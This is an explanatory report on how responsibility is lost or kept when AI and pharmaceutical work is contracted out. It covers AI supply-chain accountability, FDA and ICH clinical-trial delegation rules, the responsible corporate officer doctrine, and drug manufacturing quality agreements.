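# Keeping responsibility for AI systems when the work is outsourced to contractors

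## How does responsibility get lost when work is contracted out?

Outsourcing means paying another organisation to do work that a company could have given to its own staff. AI companies often hire some firms to label and rate training data and others to test the model. Their customers also hire contractors to fit the finished system into a business and run it from day to day. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, can now pass parts of a task to other agents. Most of this outsourcing is ordinary commerce, and a specialist firm will often do the job better than the buyer could. But when something goes wrong, every party can blame another, sometimes truthfully.

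Drug companies have faced the same problem for decades. A drug company may hire outside firms to run its clinical trials, make its tablets and test them, but regulators still expect it to oversee those firms and answer for the result. Whether AI companies could work under a similar rule depends first on what "responsibility" means, since the word covers several things that a contract can assign to different parties.

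### Four meanings of one word

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It distinguishes causing an event, holding a role with tasks and duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A slightly different division is more useful for following work down a chain of contractors: duty, control, answerability and liability. A party has a duty when a law, a contract or its role requires something of it. It has control when it can change the outcome. It is answerable when it must explain itself to someone entitled to ask, and liable when it must pay or be punished.

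In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines an actor as accountable when it must justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Contracted work is a reason to treat the justification and the consequences separately, because one party may explain the conduct while another faces the consequences. Ordinary law already separates liability from control. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that this vicarious responsibility does not require the employer to have contributed to the harm.

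A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to sort incoming scans by urgency, and a rule requires it to train everyone who operates the system. The hospital fills its night shifts through a staffing agency, which picks the operators and briefs them from slides that the software vendor wrote two versions ago. One night a temporary operator mistakes a warning for a routine notice and clears it, and a patient with a bleed on the brain waits until morning.

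Responsibility was split among several parties, though nobody lied and quite possibly nobody broke a contract. The hospital had the duty to train the operator, but the agency had control, since it chose the operator and ran the briefing. The regulator for medical software asks the vendor to explain the failure, but the vendor doesn't know who was on shift. The agency's contract caps its liability at one month's fees, so the hospital's insurer pays the family, and the operator loses the job.

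*What's my role?* lists some ways a duty like this can fail: it can be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. At the hospital, the agency's contract might never mention the scan system. The agency and the vendor might both have promised training, and each left it to the other. Or the agency might have accepted the task in an annex that its night desk staff have never read.

The operator's dismissal also fits a pattern. Porter and colleagues describe how blame tends to settle on the nearest human, whom other writers have compared to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the shock. Their real-world example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. A temporary worker at the end of a contractor chain is also very close to the system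 and very easy to blame.

### Many hands and short sight

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called part of this difficulty the problem of many hands, a name still in use. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, putting all the blame on the official at the top or spreading it over the whole body. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

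Those questions undercut some common excuses. People in large organisations often say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and they are often right. But Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse works for one person, it works for the next, until nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular slip can still be responsible if slips of that kind were likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish fast.

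Thompson's real example of a contractor chain is the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, in which a drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. BP, Halliburton and Transocean had each made identifiable mistakes. Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught faults in the equipment. When the rig exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. Many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies time or money. Many of these errors can be traced to particular people, and Thompson thinks investigators should do so. But he concedes that the individual faults together don't account for all of the harm. He proposes appointing overseers in advance whose specific job is to monitor the organizational structure and fix its problems, so that someone is clearly at fault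 if it fails again.

The problem of many hands mainly concerns judgement after the event, when an investigator who has every document may still struggle to divide the blame. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a problem that begins earlier. A firm in an AI supply chain can generally see the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with in turn, but beyond that it may have no way of knowing who is involved or what they do. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon.

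Each company's limited view of the supply chain matters most for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was built and where people will use it. The company that built the model doesn't know the second and its customers don't know the first, so in many cases nobody can assess the risks reliably. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example involving system prompts, the standing instructions that firms add to a language model's input to steer it. Several firms in a chain may each add their own, and each can see only what it added, although the model's behaviour depends on the combination.

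Companies could avoid more of this blindness than the word "horizon" suggests. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services, and send data labelling to countries where the work carries lower costs and less legal risk. A large company that could write a right to information into its contracts but doesn't has chosen not to know, and by Thompson's standard its ignorance is no excuse. A small customer of a giant cloud company has a better excuse because it cannot negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data flows between firms and checking customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, though they expect no easy fix.

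Some people also decline to examine problems they could see. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that ask developers to consider the harm their systems might do. The engineers readily acknowledged that harm was possible, but tended to think that dealing with it was a job for somebody else, further up or down the chain. One man who had assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because it was an open-source project, or for biased translations, because "final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another engineer had no time for such questions. Some teams gave contractors the paperwork, including the model card, which describes a model and its limitations.

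The researchers interviewed 27 people, found partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate the current generation of AI products. They do show how a duty can go unmet without anyone refusing it, and they suggest that engineers have more control than they tend to claim. One team disliked a client's request to track the movements of garment workers and kept postponing the project until the client gave up.

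### The chain behind an AI system

A typical contracting chain has six kinds of participant. The table shows the work each one does and what it is unlikely to see.

| Participant | Work | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs and trains the model | How customers will use it; conditions at the vendor's own subcontractors |
| Annotation vendor and its workers | Label, write or rate data for training and testing | Which products the data end up shaping |
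| Testing firm | Looks for faults and dangerous abilities | Changes to the model after the test; the setting in which people will use it |
| Integrator | Adapts the model and connects it to a customer's data and software | How the developer trained the model; instructions that other firms added |
| Deployer | Uses the system under its own authority, sometimes with temporary staff | Weaknesses that firms further up already know about |
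| AI agents | Carry out tasks with tools and other agents | The agent's user may not know which other agents it has brought in |

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and concluded that the supply chain is better understood as a network than as a line. One company often plays several roles, and data from users flow back to developers. Public documents leave out private deals, and the coverage is densest around the large model companies, so the small subcontractors that do a good deal of the outsourced work are presumably the worst documented.

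Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no participant sees or controls the whole chain. They place the recipient at the far end, as the person who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. That person may struggle to find anyone to complain to. With few records along the chain, each firm can plausibly blame another, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

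AI agents lengthen the contracting chain without adding anyone who could be at fault. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties. On this view, a company that hands a task to an agent keeps the duties that come with it, even if it doesn't realize this.

### When a duty survives outsourcing

A duty survives outsourcing when someone is named as responsible for it, has the information and power to carry it out, and faces consequences for failing.

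The work above supports each condition. Thompson wants specific overseers, named beforehand, who know the organisation well and are independent of the people they watch. Reed and colleagues take up an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. Power here includes the freedom to act, and Porter and colleagues warn against giving an engineer a delivery date that conflicts with the duty to make the product safe. The need for consequences comes from Bovens's account of accountability and from common sense, since a contractor that loses nothing by neglecting a task will sooner or later neglect it.

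In the hypothetical hospital example, the hospital and the agency each met only some of the conditions. The hospital was the named holder and stood to pay, but it did not know who had received what training. The agency knew and could have acted, but the cap on its liability left it with little to lose. The hospital could fix this without hiring permanent operators by demanding training records before each shift, turning away anyone without them, and renegotiating the cap.

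One way to decide who is responsible is to give each duty to whoever already has the knowledge and control to perform it. Reed and colleagues lean this way. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but allocate more responsibility to developers and integrators, according to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. They argue that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Cobbe and colleagues, criticising the draft EU AI Act, add that a firm may just pretend to perform a duty it cannot perform. The alternative is to give the duty to one company at the top of the contracting chain and leave it to obtain the knowledge and control through contracts with its suppliers and inspections of them. This is more demanding, but it gives the company with the most bargaining power a reason to use that power.

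Drug regulation broadly takes the second course, which makes it a useful comparison. The sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing it, can hand over the work but must still oversee it. Manufacturers have had decades to write agreements with their contractors and audit them, and regulators have had as long to find out where this fails. *No One to Blame* (2026) makes the disputed claim that AI accountability cannot be achieved under certain conditions, among them supply chains and outsourcing. If drug companies have stayed answerable through long chains of contractors, that conclusion is too pessimistic, at least for outsourcing itself.

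The comparison is limited because a drug company can hold a contractor to a fixed recipe and test each batch against it, whereas AI developers regularly update their models. Cobbe and colleagues note that the chain itself may also differ from one use to the next, depending on the data that pass through it.

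## What may a drug sponsor hand to a contractor, and what does it keep?

A drug sponsor may hand contractors almost all the work of a clinical trial, including designing the study, choosing the doctors who will run it, checking the doctors' records and preparing the papers for the regulator. American and international rules both allow this, but they differ on whether the legal duty moves with the work, and therefore on whom a regulator can punish when a contractor makes a mistake.

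### Transferring the duty, or only the work

The American rule is 21 CFR 312.52, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. It is part of the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the government's online text of the rules for testing new drugs on people. A sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contract research organization, an independent contractor that takes on at least one of them. The sponsor must put the transfer in writing. If it transfers only some obligations, it must describe each one, and the sponsor keeps any obligation the document doesn't describe. If it transfers all of them, a general statement is enough.

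The contractor must then follow the regulations for each obligation it has assumed, and it faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails to comply. For those obligations, the word "sponsor" in the regulations also covers the contractor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the 1987 rule in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3*. It had first proposed requiring a specific description of the obligations in every transfer. Some commenters objected that a sponsor often can't provide this before a study begins. FDA dropped the requirement for complete transfers but kept it for partial ones, so that a contractor would know its exact obligations before starting. Another commenter wanted an explicit promise that FDA would not punish a sponsor alongside its contractor. FDA thought this unnecessary and replied that it did not contemplate administrative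 action against a sponsor solely because a contractor had failed to perform duties transferred to it. But the sponsor remains responsible for the quality and integrity of any data it submits.

Under the international standard, by contrast, a sponsor may transfer all of its "activities", a term that covers tasks, duties and functions, but it keeps "ultimate responsibility" for protecting the participants and for the reliability of the data. Regulators and drug companies write the standard together through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The rule on responsibility is in section 3.6.6 of the current European text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

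Suppose a sponsor hires a contractor to monitor its trial, which means visiting hospitals and comparing the reported data with patients' records, and transfers this obligation in writing. The contractor's staff skip half the visits, and one hospital enrols patients who are too ill to qualify. Under the American rule, FDA can act directly against the contractor, and under its 1987 statement it would not act against the sponsor for the missed visits alone. But the sponsor can't safely rely on that hospital's results when it applies for approval. Under ICH E6(R3), the sponsor is also responsible for the missed visits. An inspector can ask why the sponsor chose this firm, what performance figures it saw, and what it did about the missed visits.

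FDA assigns responsibility for contractors' work differently in drug and device trials. Its inspection manual, *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), notes that the medical device regulations neither define contract research organizations nor set out their responsibilities. FDA therefore holds the sponsor of a device trial responsible for any regulatory failure by its contractor. If a firm did the same monitoring work for a drug trial and a device trial, FDA could take action against the firm for failures in the drug trial, but would hold the sponsor responsible for failures in the device trial.

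Both designs have a weakness. If the duty moves to the contractor, the contractor has good reason to be careful, but the sponsor has some reason to transfer as much as possible and stop checking the work. The sponsor has every reason to check if it keeps the duty, but the contractor then has only its contract and its reputation as reasons to be careful. The American drug rule reduces its weakness by keeping the sponsor responsible for the data, which are what the sponsor is paying for.

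### How the two rules coexist

The rules can coexist because they have different legal force. FDA released ICH E6(R3) as final guidance in September 2025 (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*), but FDA guidance is advisory, so section 312.52 remains the binding rule in the United States. The guideline also makes every transfer subject to local regulation. A sponsor running a trial at hospitals in Boston and Berlin would be wise to list the transferred obligations, as the American rule requires, and to supervise the contractor as if the sponsor still held them all.

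FDA's inspectors already look for that kind of supervision. Under the FDA manual, they find out how the sponsor chose its contractors and collect every version of the written agreements for critical services. They also read minutes and emails, and establish who made the final decision on each outsourced activity. If both companies had written procedures, the inspectors find out which company's procedures the staff followed. In 2011, FDA official Ann Meeker O'Connell said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality* that the usual problem was that sponsors transferred obligations unclearly or oversaw the contractor only to a limited extent during the work.

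Responsibility is hard to settle when a contractor fails even though the sponsor chose it carefully and supervised it properly. FDA's 1987 statement would protect the sponsor from administrative action. The guideline would leave the sponsor responsible but sets no penalties of its own, so the consequences depend on national law.

### What the sponsor has to do under ICH E6(R3)

Under the guideline, the sponsor should obtain certain powers and information from its contractors so that it can exercise its "ultimate responsibility". The guideline calls these contractors "service providers", a broader term than "contract research organization". *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes*, a summary by the University of California, San Francisco, lists central laboratories, data managers and vendors of electronic systems among the firms the term covers.

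The sponsor needs a documented agreement before the work starts, and must update it when the transferred activities change significantly. Under section 3.6.3, the contractor agrees to follow the trial's protocol (its written plan) and good clinical practice, and to keep the essential records for as long as the rules require. It must also admit the sponsor's auditors and government inspectors, including foreign inspectors, and give them direct access to its facilities and original records. A sponsor that has never seen its contractor's records therefore can't blame confidentiality when it should have secured access at the start.

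Under Section 3.6.4, as in the United States, the sponsor remains responsible for any activity it has not specifically transferred. With such a default, the hypothetical hospital would have remained responsible for the training if the agency's contract didn't mention it. But even with this default and perfect paperwork, two firms can each assume that the other is doing the job.

Before hiring a contractor, the sponsor must assess whether the contractor can do the work (section 3.6.7). The sponsor must then supply the protocol where necessary and any other documents the contractor needs. Section 3.6.8 gives the sponsor access to the information it needs to choose and oversee a contractor, such as standard operating procedures and performance figures. The contractor should run a suitable quality system and report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the results.

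Section 3.6.10 lets a contractor rely on its existing quality procedures, even if they were not designed for clinical trials, as long as they are fit for the purpose. This is sensible, since a software company with thousands of customers is unlikely to rebuild its quality system for one trial. But somebody has to judge whether the existing system is good enough, and the sponsor may know much less about software than the contractor does.

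The international rule goes furthest beyond the American one on subcontracting. The eCFR definition of a contract research organization covers an independent contractor "with the sponsor". Read literally, that excludes a firm hired by the contractor, although the contractor is still responsible for the obligations it assumed. Under section 3.6.9 of the guideline, the sponsor should ensure appropriate oversight of important activities, including any that a service provider has subcontracted, so the sponsor's duty extends to firms it has no contract with.

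The guideline leaves the sponsor to work out how to oversee subcontractors. Its sections on agreements don't require a contractor to ask permission before subcontracting, or to name the firms it uses. A careful sponsor will write both conditions into its contract, along with a right to visit the subcontractor. Otherwise it may be responsible for work by a company it has never heard of. Cobbe and colleagues described this problem in AI supply chains as the accountability horizon. The oversight rule also covers only "important" activities, and the sponsor initially decides which ones are important.

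Section 3.9.5 gives the sponsor similar freedom. The extent of oversight should fit the trial's complexity and risks, so a small study of a familiar drug doesn't need as much as a large study of a new one. Oversight includes quality assurance and quality control of the contractor's trial work. Later sections of this report cover the two main tools, quality agreements and audits.

Some trials have several sponsors, such as two universities that designed the study together. Section 3.6.11 requires them to have a documented agreement on who is responsible for what, and all of them are responsible for anything it leaves unassigned. This is harsher than the default for contractors, where the sponsor always keeps any unassigned responsibility. Each co-sponsor could be held responsible for anything missing from the agreement, so each has a reason to read it closely.

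The other case concerns the investigator, the doctor or other qualified person who runs the trial at a hospital or clinic. Investigators also have responsibilities that they may delegate. Sometimes the sponsor finds a firm to do part of the investigator's job, such as sending nurses to participants' homes. Section 3.6.5 requires the sponsor to give the investigator information about the firm, and the investigator keeps both the final decision on whether to use it and the responsibility for its work. But an investigator may find it awkward to reject a firm that the sponsor has already chosen for every other hospital in the trial, and the information for judging the firm comes from the sponsor. The investigator could therefore be responsible for the firm's work without having much control.

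### Who makes sure that contract staff know the job?

Section 2.3.2 of the guideline makes investigators responsible for training the people to whom they delegate work at a trial site, including staff provided by other parties. The investigator must ensure that these people are appropriately qualified and adequately informed about the protocol, the drug and their own tasks. If the hypothetical hospital had been running a drug trial, the agency might still have briefed the temporary operator, but the investigator would have had to make sure that the briefing was adequate.

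Section 3.4 likewise requires the sponsor to use appropriately qualified people for the activities it assigns them, from statisticians to auditors. When a contractor supplies those people, this duty largely overlaps with the sponsor's duty to select a suitable contractor. American law is more specific about monitors. Under 21 CFR 312.53, the sponsor must select a monitor qualified by training and experience. The sponsor may transfer this obligation to a contract research organization, which then chooses the monitor and answers to FDA for the choice.

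The amount of training people need depends on the job. Under section 2.3.2, training should cover what they need to carry out trial tasks that go beyond their usual training and experience. A nurse who takes blood every day doesn't need to be taught how, but does need to know if this trial's samples must reach a freezer within half an hour. Galio, a vice president at Veeva, reads the new guideline as demanding more and recommends documenting all training for site staff and outside partners. Veeva sells software for keeping such records, and section 2.3.2 is worded less strictly than Galio's reading suggests.

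Drug factories work under a stricter rule, 21 CFR 211.25, which requires each person who makes, processes, packs or holds a drug product to have the education, training and experience to do the assigned job. The training must cover both good manufacturing practice and the person's particular operations, and it must continue for as long as the person does the work. The rule applies regardless of who employs the person, so a temporary worker on a contractor's packing line needs the same competence as a permanent employee doing the same job at the company named on the box.

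Checking all this is harder than requiring it. FDA tells its inspectors to determine whether a contractor's employees have suitable qualifications, and whether anyone gave the contractor training specific to the protocol. Asking these questions at the hospital would have exposed the out-of-date slides fairly quickly. But a signed attendance sheet is mostly evidence of attendance, so a supervisor has to watch or test an operator to find out whether they can tell a warning from a routine notice.

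### The person who signs for each batch

The duties described so far mostly belong to companies. A company can't be embarrassed or go to prison, and its employees may each assume that a colleague has checked. Drug law therefore also assigns some duties to individuals.

Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a company with a licence to manufacture or import medicines must have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal, who has a relevant scientific degree and practical experience in drug manufacturing. Before the company can release a batch for sale, the Qualified Person must certify that the manufacturer made and checked it in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Even if a contractor in India makes the tablets, a Qualified Person in the EU must certify each batch after it arrives.

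The Qualified Person looks much like Thompson's idea of an overseer appointed in advance. Everyone knows who the Qualified Person is, and that person can stop a batch by refusing to sign. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects the job, so a careless signature puts a career at risk. The weak point is information, because nobody can personally watch every stage of production on two continents. The Qualified Person therefore relies on records, audits of the contractor and other people's confirmations. The Qualified Person also usually works for, or takes fees from, a company that wants to sell the batch.

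### The executive who answers afterwards

In the United States, a company's quality control unit approves or rejects batches, and no single licensed individual has to certify them. But if the company breaks food and drug law, an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct the violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor, a lesser crime, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the executive intended the violation or even knew about it.

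The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeals court threw out the conviction, reasoning that ordinarily only the company could be the offender. The Supreme Court restored the conviction. It held that a corporation acts only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment had committed the offence.

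Under the same law, a seller who had received the goods in good faith could avoid the penalties by producing a signed guaranty from a supplier in the United States that the goods complied with the Act. Buffalo Pharmacal had no such guaranty, and the judges left open whether one would protect a company that had put its own label on somebody else's drug. The exception matters for outsourcing because it lets a seller shift criminal risk to its supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that responsibility stays at the top.

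There was no evidence that Dotterweich had known about the shipments. Justice Murphy objected in dissent, as critics still do, that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no evil intention. The majority admitted that the law could cause hardship, but held that Congress had chosen to put it on people who at least had an opportunity to inform themselves rather than on members of the public who could not protect themselves.

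*Dotterweich* left unclear what an executive had to do, or fail to do, to be guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and still found some evidence of them the following March. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park pleaded not guilty. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and believed he could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each.

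The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that executives with the relevant authority must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures that prevent them. Delegating the work does not relieve them of that duty. The Philadelphia letter mattered because it had warned Park that the system of delegation was failing, and largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities.

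The judges also answered the complaint about fault, saying that the law doesn't demand the impossible. A defendant may present evidence of having been "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, and the government then has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had the power. The majority observed that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to do something about basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. On this view the executive is at fault for failing to use a power that came with the job. Justice Stewart, who dissented with two others, accepted a negligence standard but thought the jury had never heard it. Stewart wrote that the trial judge's instructions amounted to telling jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that Park was guilty.

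The majority's answer is persuasive for Park, who had received a written warning, but weaker for an executive who had no warning and ran a reasonable system. It can be hard to tell whether such an executive had the power to prevent a violation or merely held a senior job, and using contractors makes it harder. Park could give orders to the warehouse staff, while an executive whose contractor runs the warehouse can only enforce the contract. A court might more readily accept that this executive was powerless, but it might also ask who agreed to a contract without a right to inspect. Neither case settles which argument would win.

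The objection is also stronger when the penalty is prison. *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*, by the law firm Liskow, describes how two executives of an egg company received three-month sentences after a salmonella outbreak. They argued that imprisoning people for violations they had not known about denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. They lost in the appeals court in 2016. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) cites that case, *DeCoster*, as authority for convicting officers who were neither involved in a violation nor aware of it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017, which left the doctrine in place without a ruling from that court on whether prison goes too far.

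Such prosecutions were already relatively rare, according to Liskow, and the federal government has since discouraged them. An executive order of 9 May 2025 described criminal enforcement of offences that require no guilty mind as "generally disfavored". Johnson, Bienvenu and colleagues note in *Changes in Approach to Criminal Liability* that, under the order, prosecution is most appropriate where the defendant allegedly knew that the conduct was unlawful. The order steers agencies towards civil and administrative measures instead, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) suggests that this may matter especially for companies that FDA regulates. The order can't repeal the statute or overrule *Park*, so an executive who ignores a warning letter still risks prosecution, although a civil or administrative case is more likely for now.

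## What does a quality agreement settle, and what can it not settle?

When one company, which regulators call the owner, pays another to make its drug, the two divide the work in a written quality agreement. It assigns each manufacturing and quality task, such as servicing the machines, training the packing staff or investigating a failed test, to one or both of them.

FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), the main American guide to writing quality agreements, is advisory. American regulations don't require a quality agreement, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *Good Quality Agreements Support Compliance with CGMP* (2018) points out. They do require firms to put their quality unit's duties and procedures in writing and follow them, and an agreement is a convenient way to do that when two firms share the work.

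### Three rules behind the agreement

Under 21 CFR 200.10(b), FDA regards a contractor's plant as "an extension of the manufacturer's own facility" (eCFR, *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers*, 1975). For the manufacturer, a dirty room at the contractor's plant is therefore much the same as one in its own.

The same section limits what a contractor can keep secret. FDA may tell the owner what its inspectors found at the contractor's plant if the findings bear on the owner's product, and it takes the view that a contractor agrees to this by accepting the work. FDA also doesn't accept that a contractor may withhold validation results from the owner as trade secrets. (Validation means showing that a method or process reliably does what it should.)

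Under 21 CFR 211.22(a), in the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the owner's quality unit must approve or reject products that another company makes, packs or holds for it under contract. Vilvet Pharmaceuticals, a Pennsylvania company that FDA inspected in June 2018, had a quality agreement that made both parties responsible for following the rules but left the approval or rejection of every product to the contractor alone. According to ECA Academy's *Warning Letter*, FDA rejected this division because the owner must make the final decision. ECA Academy, which trains drug manufacturers, adds that European rules would allow an outside partner to make that decision.

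Congress added the third rule in 2012 by amending the drug statute so that good manufacturing practice (GMP) expressly covers oversight and control of manufacturing, including managing the risks of raw materials. FDA describes the amendment as self-executing, meaning it applied without new regulations. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture didn't conform to GMP, so an owner that neglects its suppliers can be selling an adulterated drug even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets.

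### What the two firms write down

Most agreements have five parts, according to FDA. The first covers purpose and scope, including which services the contractor will provide and for which products. The second defines terms to prevent misunderstandings. If the owner thinks a "deviation" is any departure from the written process, and the contractor thinks it is only a departure that ruins a batch, the owner won't hear about most departures.

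Another part of the agreement explains how the firms will resolve disagreements about quality. The two quality units will sometimes differ over whether a batch is good enough, and it helps to have a procedure before the customer is waiting for the delivery. But the procedure can't oblige the owner to release a batch that its own quality unit has rejected, because the regulation gives that unit the decision. The agreement also needs terms for its own revision, so that it stays accurate as the factory changes.

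The longest part covers manufacturing activities. For each activity, the firms record whether the owner, the contractor or both will do it. They list the address of every site and the work done there. They decide who maintains the equipment, who checks the suppliers of ingredients, who samples and tests, and who investigates when a laboratory result falls outside the permitted range. The owner gets the right to audit the plant routinely and when it has a specific concern.

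Much of this part covers information the parties must share. The owner has to pass on what it learned while developing the drug, and the contractor has to report what it learns while making it, including all its laboratory results. Contractors often work for several owners, so an inspector may find something wrong on a line that makes a competitor's product. FDA wants the parties to agree beforehand on what the contractor will report about such findings, and when.

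### Change control

Change control is the procedure for deciding who must be told about a change, and who must approve it, before anyone makes it. FDA considers it one of the most critical parts of the agreement.

Suppose a contractor wants to buy its capsule shells from a cheaper supplier. It first checks whether the agreement lets it make this kind of change on its own or requires the owner's approval. If approval is required, the firm named in the agreement runs tests to show that the process still works with the new shells. The quality units then review the results, and the firms determine whether FDA must also approve the change or can be told about it in an annual report. The contractor orders the shells only after these steps are complete.

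FDA's list of changes for a quality agreement to cover includes some that look harmless, such as a new way of numbering batches or a new shipping method. It also includes changes to which other products share the production line. Residues can pass from one product to the next, so a new customer's product can affect an existing customer's, though the contractor might not consider the new customer any of the existing customer's business. Pharmaceutical Technology describes a contractor that made toxic car-care products and oral medicines on the same equipment. FDA sent warning letters to both the contractor and the owner of the medicine.

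Change control can also prevent a contractor from fixing a flawed process. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, the ingredients of a powder keep separating. The contractor adjusts its equipment without success and concludes that the process needs a redesign. The agreement requires the owner's approval for that, and the owner refuses. The contractor keeps using the flawed process, and FDA considers the contractor in violation.

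The contractor could presumably have stayed within the law only by stopping production, which risked losing the customer. The two firms could make that choice easier by agreeing in advance that the contractor may stop without penalty once it has reported a quality problem in writing. Because that promise is about money, it would probably go into a document other than the quality agreement.

### Why the price is in another document

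FDA recommends keeping prices, delivery terms, confidentiality and limits on liability out of the quality agreement. The agreement should be separate from the commercial contract, or at least detachable from it. FDA's inspectors may ask to read it, and a company can then hand it over without showing them its prices. The firms can also revise a testing procedure without renegotiating the commercial contract.

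Quality staff from both firms should help draft the agreement. They know, for example, that a steriliser needs fresh checks after a repair, or that two laboratories can get different results from the same method. A lawyer or a purchasing manager would probably leave such things out. *GMP Quality / Technical Agreements* (2014), a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that quality staff do most of the drafting and that the firms don't always take legal advice.

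When different people write the quality agreement and the commercial contract, the two documents can contradict each other, and the quality staff may have no say over what the contractor loses if it breaks its promises. At the hypothetical hospital, even if a quality agreement had clearly assigned the operators' training, the cap on the agency's liability would still have applied. A quality agreement assigns duties and some control but leaves liability to the commercial contract and the courts.

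### Leaking seals and unrecorded powder

The two firms can divide the work between themselves however they like, but neither can use the agreement as a defence against the regulator. FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases.

In one example, a contractor makes an injectable drug in a plant with broken equipment, tarnished pipes and leaking seals. The quality agreement makes the owner responsible for upgrades and maintenance, but the owner has done neither. The contractor has a fair complaint against the owner and might win damages. But FDA still holds the contractor in violation, because it chose to keep making the drug on that equipment. The owner appears to be in violation too, because it remains responsible for ensuring that its products comply with GMP.

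The other case concerns batch records, the step-by-step account of how a factory made each batch. The contractor adds reclaimed powder, material recovered for reuse, but the batch records don't mention it. The contractor replies that its records meet the quality agreement's requirements. FDA agrees but still finds a violation, because the records don't describe how the batches were actually made. If the powder was later found to be contaminated, nobody could use the records to find the affected batches.

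The owner in the equipment case broke a promise, while the contractor in the powder case followed a defective agreement. A company that checks only whether its contractor is following the agreement would miss defects in the agreement itself.

FDA applies the same reasoning to real companies. According to The Medicine Maker's *Don't forget to check your CMO*, FDA found unsanitary conditions and fabricated laboratory records at Brassica Pharma, a contractor making eye medicines, then inspected the owner, AACE Pharmaceuticals, and sent it a warning letter as well. RAPS's *FDA warns contract manufacturer for GMP violations* reports that FDA also told a contractor, Cosmetic Manufacturers, that it is responsible for the quality of the drugs it makes, regardless of its agreement with its customer.

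One company went further and told FDA that it was only a distributor with "no manufacturing capabilities" and that a contractor made its products. Pharmaceutical Technology notes that the contractor was at the same address and shared staff with the company. FDA sent the company a warning letter and put it on import alert, which lets officials hold its goods at the border.

### Subcontractors and the European rule

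European rules are stricter than American ones about having an agreement and about subcontracting. The European Commission's *Chapter 7 Outsourced Activities* (2012), part of the EU's GMP guide, requires a written contract that clearly establishes each party's duties. The contractor should not pass any of the work to a third party until the client has evaluated and approved the arrangement. The contract should also let the client audit mutually agreed subcontractors, and the client should have access to what the contractor learns when it assesses a subcontractor.

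The clinical trial guideline does not require prior approval. FDA's guidance on quality agreements is also looser than chapter 7. It cites an international recommendation that agreements cover subcontracting but leaves the terms to the parties. An American owner that wants a veto over subcontracting should therefore write one into the agreement.

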